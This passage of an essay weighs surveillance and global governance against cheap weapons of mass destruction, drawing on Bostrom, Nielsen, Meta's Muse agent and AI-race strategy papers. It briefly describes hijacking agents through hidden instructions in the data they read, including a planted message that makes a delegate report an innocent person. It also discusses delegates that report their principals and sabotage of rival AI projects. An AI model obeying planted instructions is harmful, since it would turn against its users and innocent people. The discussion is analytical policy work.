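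In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess the suitability of employees with access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in such rules. Countries don't coordinate them, so an attacker can look for the country with the laxest rules, and the rules focus on biological samples even though information and technology are increasingly the main concern. Delegates would make the second weakness worse by helping people work outside any known laboratory.

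### What a private mode would hide

As of 2026, Meta monitors how people use its agent, Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes separate models and classifiers that inspect requests to Muse's main model and its answers for severe risks and for attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. These checks run outside the part of the system where the agent works. Meta's policies do not allow it to look inside users' virtual machines, but SiliconANGLE reports that a Meta vice president told *Wired* it technically could. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) notes that Meta can also train its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, though users can turn this off. Anthropic and OpenAI also look for misuse on their services.

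Zuckerberg wants a private mode that would leave the company with nothing to hand over, even to a court, because Meta's essay rules out any way for a provider to "grant access" to a user's information. Meta has already built something similar for simple conversations. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes Meta's Incognito Chat, which does not save conversations. Meta says only the user can read them. Meta contrasts it with other apps' incognito modes, whose operators can still see the questions and answers.

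The feature uses WhatsApp's Private Processing technology. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a user's device first contacts a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a server that even the server's owner cannot look into. The device checks a cryptographic record of the software running there against a third party's list of approved code. If they match, the device encrypts the user's request with a temporary key that Meta does not have, and the AI processes the request inside the sealed area.

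eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinize an AI system when even the company cannot see what people asked. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* accepts that this makes safety work based on human review harder, but argues that Meta made the right choice.

A private mode need not remove every safeguard. Meta could run its classifiers inside the sealed area, where they could block a dangerous request without showing it to anyone. But Meta's staff could no longer read a conversation to check whether a classifier had been wrong, connect one user's requests with another's, or discover a trick that the classifiers had missed.

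Even with a private mode, police with a warrant could seize a suspect's devices and perhaps get the key to the virtual machine. The private mode would therefore mainly prevent mass searches, while leaving some room for targeted ones. This seems a good compromise for ordinary crime, but it is much less adequate against a virus that could kill billions, because the police would need a reason to suspect the person before the attack.

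### Revealing only what is needed

Surveillance systems could reveal much less than the Panopticon does. Bostrom uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements in which a decision-maker sees only the information they legitimately need, and several independent parties must give permission before the system operates.

*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a simple form of partial disclosure, in which parents can see the topics their children raise with Meta AI but not the conversations. Meta also has a scam detector that runs on the user's own device. Meta says that messages never leave the device and that the company receives only anonymous totals, with enough random noise added to hide any one person's data. Meta can use these totals to check that the detector works, but the police could not use them to identify a suspect. A system for preventing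 mass murder would have to identify at least the suspect, and would probably have to reveal some evidence as well.

Requiring several parties' consent can make abuse much harder. Suppose a court, an elected committee and a civil liberties group each hold a key, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of approving an abusive request. If all three must agree, an abusive request has a 0.1 percent chance of approval. But if each has a 95 percent chance of approving a legitimate request in time, only 86 percent of legitimate requests would succeed. Requiring two of the three keys would raise that to 99 percent, but it would also raise the chance of abuse to about 3 percent. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, since a government that controlled all three appointments would in effect hold every key.

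Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to surveillance that is both highly effective and fairly resistant to abuse, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He warns that people might subvert the project while building it, and that some flaws might appear only after a period of normal use. Even if the system worked perfectly, other governments could copy it without the safeguards.

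Nielsen has a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this to relying on provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if well-meaning people built every superintelligence.

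Nielsen observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. He asks why, and whether good design could prevent the remaining harms. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among organizations with different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it means people have hardly tried some obvious improvements.

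The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot arrest anyone, as Nielsen acknowledges, and its customers can buy another phone. A system that had to catch every plotter could not let anyone opt out. Nielsen also says that surveillance tends more naturally toward monopoly than computing does, which makes it harder to see how competition would restrain it. He is very hesitant about universal surveillance. Provably beneficial surveillance is so far only a goal, since he left its design for later work.

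### Delegates as guards

Delegates might be able to check on their principals themselves. A delegate could refuse to help with mass murder and also report its principal's plans to the authorities. Almost no delegate would ever have to send them anything. A delegate might also make fewer mistakes than a camera because it would have more context, such as that a person asking about nerve gas was writing a novel.

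People planning an attack would avoid such a delegate or alter it. DNA suppliers and cloud companies could counter this with the method that lets a phone check Meta's sealed servers. They could demand cryptographic proof that an order came from a delegate running approved software, without reading any of the conversation behind it. Someone with an altered delegate would then be unable to buy from those companies. This wouldn't stop people from making weapons from things they already have at home.

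Honest people might also reject such delegates. Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay that nobody will trust an agent with sensitive matters if it acts against their interests. A delegate that reported only plans for mass murder would act against the interests of very few people, but everyone else would have to believe that it reported nothing else.

Somebody would also have to check the delegates. Cryptographic proof can show which software is running, but not whether it makes good judgements. Outside experts can test both. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws on one such audit. It advises developers, among other things, never to trust data that the system has not cryptographically recorded and to test whether the system detects a misbehaving component. According to Sheasha, Meta also offers the public rewards of up to $300,000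 for finding weaknesses in Muse.

Sheasha expects that Muse will still make mistakes and that people will sometimes attack it through the data it reads. If delegates could report their principals, an attacker might plant a message that made a delegate mistake an innocent person for a terrorist. Muse's design offers a partial answer. The agent's outside actions are controlled by Sentinel, a separate system that the agent cannot override. A separate program could also review each report before it reached the police. But if billions of delegates used the same reviewing program, one flaw could make them all miss the same plot or accuse the same kind of innocent person.

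### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that it would work for governments to wait until a cheap weapon appeared before deciding whether to watch everyone. Winning political support would take time and building the surveillance system would take many more years, but the warning before an attack might be only hours or days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its capacity unused.

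He quotes a 2013 warning from Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to any later government that panicked or turned malicious. Even a 0.5 percent yearly chance of such a government taking over the system would amount to about 39 percent over a century.

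Bostrom concedes that a dormant system risks "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might still reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism if the alternative were a worse system built in a panic. This is plausible if a crisis is likely and would lead governments to build a system anyway. If no cheap weapon ever appeared, people would have taken the risk for nothing, so the strength of the argument for building early depends on the evidence that such a weapon is coming.

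Personal agents could create much of the surveillance capacity without anyone deciding to build it. Bostrom mentions that smart glasses useful to the wearer could replace the neck-worn "freedom tag", and that surveillance might spread gradually because it is convenient. Zuckerberg wants people to use their agents through glasses. If billions of people wore them, a government might need only a software update to turn them into freedom tags. Private processing would offer some protection, because users' devices would refuse to connect to software that was not on the approved list, but a government could try to force its own software onto the list. Fried quotes Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who objects that confidential processing does not solve the problem of putting microphones and cameras in everyday devices.

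### Chilled speech and entrenched despotism

Bostrom writes that people who believe everything they say is on record may become more guarded and conventional, for fear of an outraged mob or permanent damage to their careers. An intolerant majority could also impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. He does not measure these effects. Nielsen offers some evidence on the other side. He says he would not have been surprised to be told in 2000 that corporate surveillance would lead to far worse abuses by 2023 than it did. But this is weak evidence about self-censorship, because people who keep quiet rarely leave a record of what they would have said.

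Delegates would make the problem more personal because people would tell them about their illnesses, debts and doubts. Some would stop if they thought the police might hear. A biologist might avoid asking how to protect people from a dangerous virus because the question resembled one an attacker would ask. Surveillance could then weaken the defences that make attacks less deadly.

Despotism would be harder to reverse, because surveillance could help a regime protect itself from rebellion. Nielsen cites the Stasi, the KGB and the Gulag as historical reasons to worry about how regimes use surveillance. But East Germany's government fell in 1989 despite its secret police. The Stasi depended on large numbers of officers and informants, who could lose faith in the regime or refuse orders. Watching everyone with AI would take far fewer people, so a future regime might not have this weakness.

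Bostrom thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis supports surveillance only for suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But a camera that can detect someone making a bomb can also detect someone printing leaflets, so only laws and institutions would keep the list of forbidden acts short. Bostrom also thinks surveillance could have benefits beyond preventing catastrophe, such as less crime and milder punishments, but he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

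In the worst case, surveillance could contribute to devastation. Bostrom imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. If several regimes did this, the deaths could reach 15 percent of the world's people. He adds that the same technology would often weaken the motive, because a ruler with such a police force could stay in power without killing anyone, and automation could make a country rich enough to support all its citizens easily.

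## Would the world need a single authority?

If one release of a virus could kill billions of people, a country that policed all its residents perfectly would still be at risk from every country that didn't. For this reason, Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities call for global governance as well as policing.

### One state that refuses

Bostrom imagines a state that will not adopt the necessary safeguards, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Although its government may be admirable in other ways, he compares it to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists, because its choice would put people everywhere at risk. He thinks even one state's refusal would be unacceptable with a weapon this powerful.

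In the earlier example, 8,000 people a year attempt mass destruction and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so the yearly chance of catastrophe is 55 percent. If states with 99 percent of the world's people stopped every attempt and the remaining states stopped none, there would be 80 attempts a year and the chance would fall to 0.8 percent. But attackers can travel, and if a tenth of the would-be attackers in the well-policed states moved to the others, there would be about 870 attempts a year and the chance would be about 8 percent.

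Delegates could make a holdout more dangerous, because software crosses borders more easily than people do. If one country let companies host delegates without limits, people elsewhere could use them over the internet. If it let a company publish the weights of an unrestricted superintelligence, closing the company later would not remove the copies other people had downloaded.

Other states may be able to deal with a holdout without a world government. They could pay it to cooperate, refuse to sell it computer chips and DNA synthesizers, or restrict travel. These measures might be enough against people who want to bomb cities, but they would be much weaker against a contagious virus, because border officials would have to stop every infected traveller. Bostrom's argument for a single authority is therefore strongest for contagious weapons, which also make universal surveillance seem necessary.

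### When states have reasons to attack

In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), the danger comes from powerful actors with fairly ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could expect some of their nuclear weapons, particularly those on submarines, to survive a surprise attack. Bostrom asks what might have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Even if both governments preferred peace, each might have attacked for fear that the other was about to. Better policing at home would not have helped, and he notes that states with strong control over their own people have fought the bloodiest wars.

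Superintelligence might create such a situation. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, lists possible causes, including AI that locates nuclear submarines, a missile shield that removes a rival's ability to retaliate, and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. An ordinary person's delegate would probably lack the resources to build these, but governments would have their own AI and far more computing power.

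The companies that make delegates face a similar problem. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg writes that a laboratory will fall behind if it does not let its AI spend a lot of computing power on improving itself, but that a self-improving system might become so efficient that it commanded more intelligence than everyone else combined. He hopes that several laboratories will reach this stage at about the same time and that people will direct most of the world's computing power towards their own goals. This might prevent one company from dominating the others, but each company would still have a reason to hurry, even if that was dangerous.

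The balance of power that Zuckerberg relies on seems likely to work if competitors who fall behind can recover. But if the first move might settle the contest permanently, competition gives everyone a reason to move too soon.

### Small harms from billions of delegates

A Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming") needs no powerful actor. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half the world's people do so. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many. One percent of the world's average output per person is about $160 a year. If people became altruistic enough to refuse any saving below 2 percent, this would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent.

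Delegates would be very good at finding such savings. A person who would hesitate to dump waste in a river might never learn that their delegate had hired the cheapest disposal company and that the company had dumped the waste in a river. Billions of delegates could also adopt the same harmful trick within days, before regulators noticed.

But delegates would also make negotiation easier. Neighbours who overuse a shared water supply because agreeing on quotas is too tedious could have their delegates agree on them overnight. Bostrom points out that when damage builds up slowly, a government can punish people afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape. This problem therefore gives little support to universal surveillance, though it does support agreements between governments, since a state could otherwise let its own people profit while other states restrained theirs. Nobody has identified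 a small harm that delegates would multiply until it devastated civilization, and the race between laboratories and states seems more serious.

### A treaty with inspectors

Bostrom's solution to the first-strike problem is to prohibit every country from using the dangerous technology destructively. For nuclear weapons, an international body would order all of them dismantled and send inspectors with as much access as they needed. The body might keep some weapons of its own in case a state secretly built new ones.

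*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch" before anyone decides to use it. The switch would be the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that mainly worries about people losing control of AI. They favour an eventual halt, which might last decades. The same powers could keep an open-weight superintelligence from reaching the apocalyptic residual, but a halt would also mean that nobody got a superintelligent delegate for a long time.

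States might refuse to sign for fear that a rival would cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. The results depend on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, and how sure the states are that anyone can build a superintelligence.

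A simplified version shows why. Suppose the states are evenly matched, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from the catastrophe. Racing is better if C is less than about 2.3. If C is higher, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because pausing would make it lose without removing the danger.

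At high values of C, then, a treaty could be in both states' interest if each could check on the other. Roussel and colleagues also find a less stable case, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the trailing state races to catch up. They cite opinion polls and statements by researchers as evidence that people increasingly expect a loss of control to be very harmful. This is encouraging for a treaty, but public fear is only loosely connected to what a government will do when it thinks a rival is cheating.

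Treaties on dangerous technologies have a mixed record. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom calculates that the world's nuclear arsenals cost well over $10 trillion. The superpowers still agreed to only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, however, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A treaty on superintelligence looks more like the nuclear case, because it would require states to give up something they think could decide a war. Bostrom adds that negotiations can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

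### One dominant power, or two

A dominant state would not need everyone's consent. Bostrom says that, for the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower would suffice if it became strong enough to impose a safeguard on the rest of the world in an emergency. He does not claim that this would be legitimate or desirable.

Trying to become that strong could cause a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider an American project to build superintelligence in the desert, modelled on the Manhattan Project, whose stated goal is a monopoly on power. Rivals could easily watch it by satellite. China would expect to be at America's mercy if the project succeeded and in danger from an uncontrolled AI if it failed, so it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it finished.

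The LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the first laboratories that build superintelligence. They could then keep dangerous abilities from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Ordinary people would still have AI, but only AI that a central authority had checked. They might, for example, use a superhuman medical researcher that could invent drugs but refused to develop a biological weapon. This is one way to enforce common limits on delegates, with the two governments setting the limits.

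The post concedes that everyone else would then depend on the whims of those governments, but argues that this might be tolerable because superintelligence could make a good life so cheap to provide that a few generous leaders could pay for everyone. If other leaders tried to get rid of the people who depended on this generosity, the generous ones could threaten them with the same terrible weapons. But this works only if some of the very few people in power are both generous and willing to risk a catastrophe for strangers.

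### A superintelligent governor

The central enforcer could also be an AI. It would not need to sleep or retire, and it might detect a forbidden weapon sooner than any human inspector. It could treat American and Chinese violations alike, if both countries trusted the people who built it.

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues that no singular superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to put some people's values above others'. He concludes that billions of agents with different goals would be safer.

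His premise is true, but it applies to human governments as well. A court that settles a dispute has to disappoint someone, and we don't usually say it isn't benevolent. A governor that only prevented mass murder would have to overrule the values of very few people, and most of us would be glad it did. The better objection is that a system able to stop any state from building a weapon could probably also stop it from doing anything else. Its makers would have to get its goals right and keep them narrow, perhaps without a chance to correct a mistake.

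In *Beware Competent World Govt*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he had long worried that a world government might decay, bring about civilization's suicide, or forbid people to settle the rest of the universe. He had hoped to prevent a collapse with futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to find the policies most likely to achieve them. He now worries most about a possibility he had overlooked, a world government that is competent but has bad values. A superintelligent governor would be the extreme case, because it would be so competent that its opponents would have little hope of it blundering.

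### Rivals who can sabotage one another

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can avoid both a world government and an uncontrolled race. They propose a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying on it and quietly corrupting its training, then attack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff is already the default between the great powers, because such projects are hard to protect.

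They suggest several ways to keep the standoff from becoming a war. States should make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of response, and build large data centres far from cities. Rivals could inspect one another's facilities, as countries once allowed unarmed flights over their territory under the Open Skies Treaty. An AI inspector might examine a laboratory's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, without revealing trade secrets. Governments could also agree on shared off-switches.

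Threats of sabotage would not deter a lone attacker, so the proposal also tries to keep dangerous AI away from such people by tracking chips and guarding model weights, both of which Toner criticized. Chips might transmit their approximate location and stop working if they were smuggled across a border or their licence expired. Developers would not publish the weights of a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Everyone could still have a hosted delegate with limits, but not a superintelligence they could run and alter at home.

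Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable. A laboratory's security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see what it was doing and interfere. This may be feasible while training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it would be less feasible if training took only a few. Sabotage would also come too late once a holdout had published a model's weights.

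They compare four possible arrangements by how much risk each involves:

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

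These are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, so the low ratings in the first row are not surprising. They also assume that the halt works, though they admit it would be difficult to implement. The ratings still make the choice clearer. Light regulation, which is closest to what Zuckerberg wants, is the only arrangement rated as having a high risk of misuse, and none of the four is rated as having a low risk of a lasting harmful regime.

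The standoff might not avoid a central authority forever. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect it to last for decades. They hope growing wealth will improve relations until states can slowly develop superintelligence together, under the supervision of several governments. Even before then, countries outside the group of great powers might notice little difference between the group and a single authority, since either could disable a project it disliked.

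### Is the danger real enough?

Hanson responded to Bostrom's argument in a November 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the disadvantages of stronger governance because people already knew them well. Hanson objected that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms.

He also doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous, because he has never seen data showing it over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg looked for a trend in 2018 and found that weapons had become much more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the heaviest ones needed large support teams. Nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. Sandberg found no strong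 trend in the damage that small groups could do.

Kelly's claim seems too strong, because rapid-fire guns have let lone killers kill more people. Hanson's general point is better. A steady rise in the harm done by individuals would be good evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis, and nobody has shown one. But a flat trend is only weak evidence against a sudden change. In Bostrom's story, the data would have looked reassuring until Szilard had his idea. The tests of AI hackers described earlier show a rapid rise in what one person could do with a computer, but not yet in how many people that person could kill.

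Hanson's last worry is that "bad cases make bad law". If governments design institutions around an extreme and unlikely disaster, they may do badly in the situations that are more likely. He observes that it is very hard to weigh extreme scenarios that favour more governance against extreme scenarios that favour less. This difficulty applies to both sides, since permanent world tyranny is also an extreme scenario. Hanson would rather make governments work better, so that people get more of the benefits of governance and fewer of the harms.

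### A tyranny with nobody outside it

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never permit an experiment that could show people a better way to live. Today, if one country adopts a disastrous economic policy, its citizens can see that neighbouring countries are doing better, and some can leave.

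A post at Econlib (2005), an economics website, argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders finds successors who share its beliefs. If freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would not face this problem because it would have no rivals. The post therefore calls movement towards world government the great political danger, and any technology that solves the problem of succession the great technological one. An immortal AI ruler would be one such technology, since it would not need a successor.

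*Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, responds to people who see danger only in governments. It argues that even Stalin's worst excesses did less harm to the average person than living without a government does in a place like Somalia. The comparison is a useful reminder that disorder also kills, but the alternative to a world government is nearly 200 separate governments, most of which work much better than Somalia's. Stalin's rule also ended when he died, and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed.

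A stronger reply is that the authority could have a very narrow job. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to settle disputes that could end in civilizational devastation. States could keep their own taxes, schools and elections, and people could still compare the results. It would be difficult to keep the job narrow when no state is strong enough to resist the authority. Nations might divide control of the inspectors between several bodies, or give the authority no army and leave enforcement to its members. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would also make it easier for a holdout to escape punishment.

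An authority with enormous power might also fail to use it well. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay that criticizes Bostrom, its author argues that a surveillance state could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even start them to protect its position. The author also mentions farm subsidies, which nearly every country keeps although economists have long known that they are wasteful. A commenter replies that strong powers could be temporary and cover only certain activities. Such limits are possible, but somebody would have to make the authority give up its powers.

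### Who could threaten the strong?

A reply to the LessWrong post rejects the hope that generous rulers would look after everyone. The commenter says that many people enjoy having power over others, and that for many this urge is much stronger than generosity. In the commenter's view, ordinary people gained political power only when guns let a peasant kill a knight. Being useful was never enough, since a slave who mines diamonds is still a slave. North Korea's rulers can protect themselves with nuclear weapons, but their subjects have no comparable weapon to use against them. The commenter concludes that wide access to cheap, destructive weapons is good because it will force the powerful to take everyone else seriously.

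This argument is uncomfortable because a world authority that disarmed everyone might well become the only one able to threaten anybody. But a contagious virus, unlike a peasant's gun, can't be aimed at a particular knight, and it threatens the peasant's neighbours as much as the king. A threat also protects people only as long as nobody carries it out. If 8 billion people could each kill millions, somebody in the apocalyptic residual would do it without making any demands. The replier expects armies to survive such attacks, but most people are civilians.

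People can also threaten the powerful by refusing to cooperate. Workers have often done this by going on strike, though strikes will be less effective if AI can do the work. As a replacement, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the state give each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. If enough citizens withheld their shares, the government would lose much of its AI. This would give people some leverage without giving anyone a weapon, provided the government could not override the keys.

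### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

Let h be the yearly risk of catastrophe without an authority and h′ the risk with one. Suppose that the authority adds a yearly risk t of lasting tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be b times as bad as the catastrophe. The authority is then worth having only if:

h − h′ > t × b

Consider an authority that prevents nine catastrophes out of ten and adds a 0.2 percent yearly risk of tyranny, and suppose that the tyranny would be three times as bad as the catastrophe. The right-hand side is then 0.6 percent. Whether the authority is worthwhile depends on how many people would attempt mass destruction, if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds:

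| | 160 attempts a year | 10 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without the authority (h) | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Yearly risk with it (h′) | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| Reduction (h − h′) | 1.44% | 0.09% |
| Cost in tyranny (t × b) | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

The answer changes at about 67 attempts a year. The evidence on how many people would try is compatible with both 10 and 160 attempts a year, so it can't settle the question. The value of t is even harder to estimate, because there has never been a world government.

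The value of b depends largely on how long the tyranny lasts. Suppose each year of it is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. A 30-year tyranny is then three times as bad as the catastrophe, as in the table. A 1,000-year tyranny is 100 times as bad, and the authority would not be worthwhile with either ten or 160 attempts a year. With 160, it is worthwhile only if the tyranny would last less than 72 years, roughly as long as the Soviet Union lasted, so it matters a great deal whether a world regime would have rivals. But if the weapon could kill everyone, b might be 1 or less. The authority would then clearly be worthwhile with 160 attempts a year, but with ten only if b were below 0.45.

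The calculation leaves out war, which could change the result. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. Spread evenly over 45 years, that is a risk of at least 1.5 percent a year, about as large as the risk from 160 attackers. An authority that prevented such wars would be far more valuable than the table suggests. But Bostrom also notes that prominent scholars think the risk was always very low. An attempt to create the authority by force could also start such a war.

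A world without a single authority could also become tyrannical. After a few catastrophic attacks, frightened governments might suspend elections and never restore them. If the authority prevented those attacks, t would be smaller than it first appears and could even be negative. Bostrom thinks the ability to stop cheap weapons of mass destruction might be worth even some overall increase in the risk of totalitarianism. The formula supports his view when such weapons are likely, but not when they are a remote possibility.

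### The rules in late 2026

In late 2026, no institution came close to being a central enforcer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, was a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord could not bind a foreign developer or a person who ran an open model at home.

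The European Union had gone further. Since 2 August, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that want European customers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate. But these powers would not let the Commission shut down a laboratory in another country or recover model weights that people had already copied.
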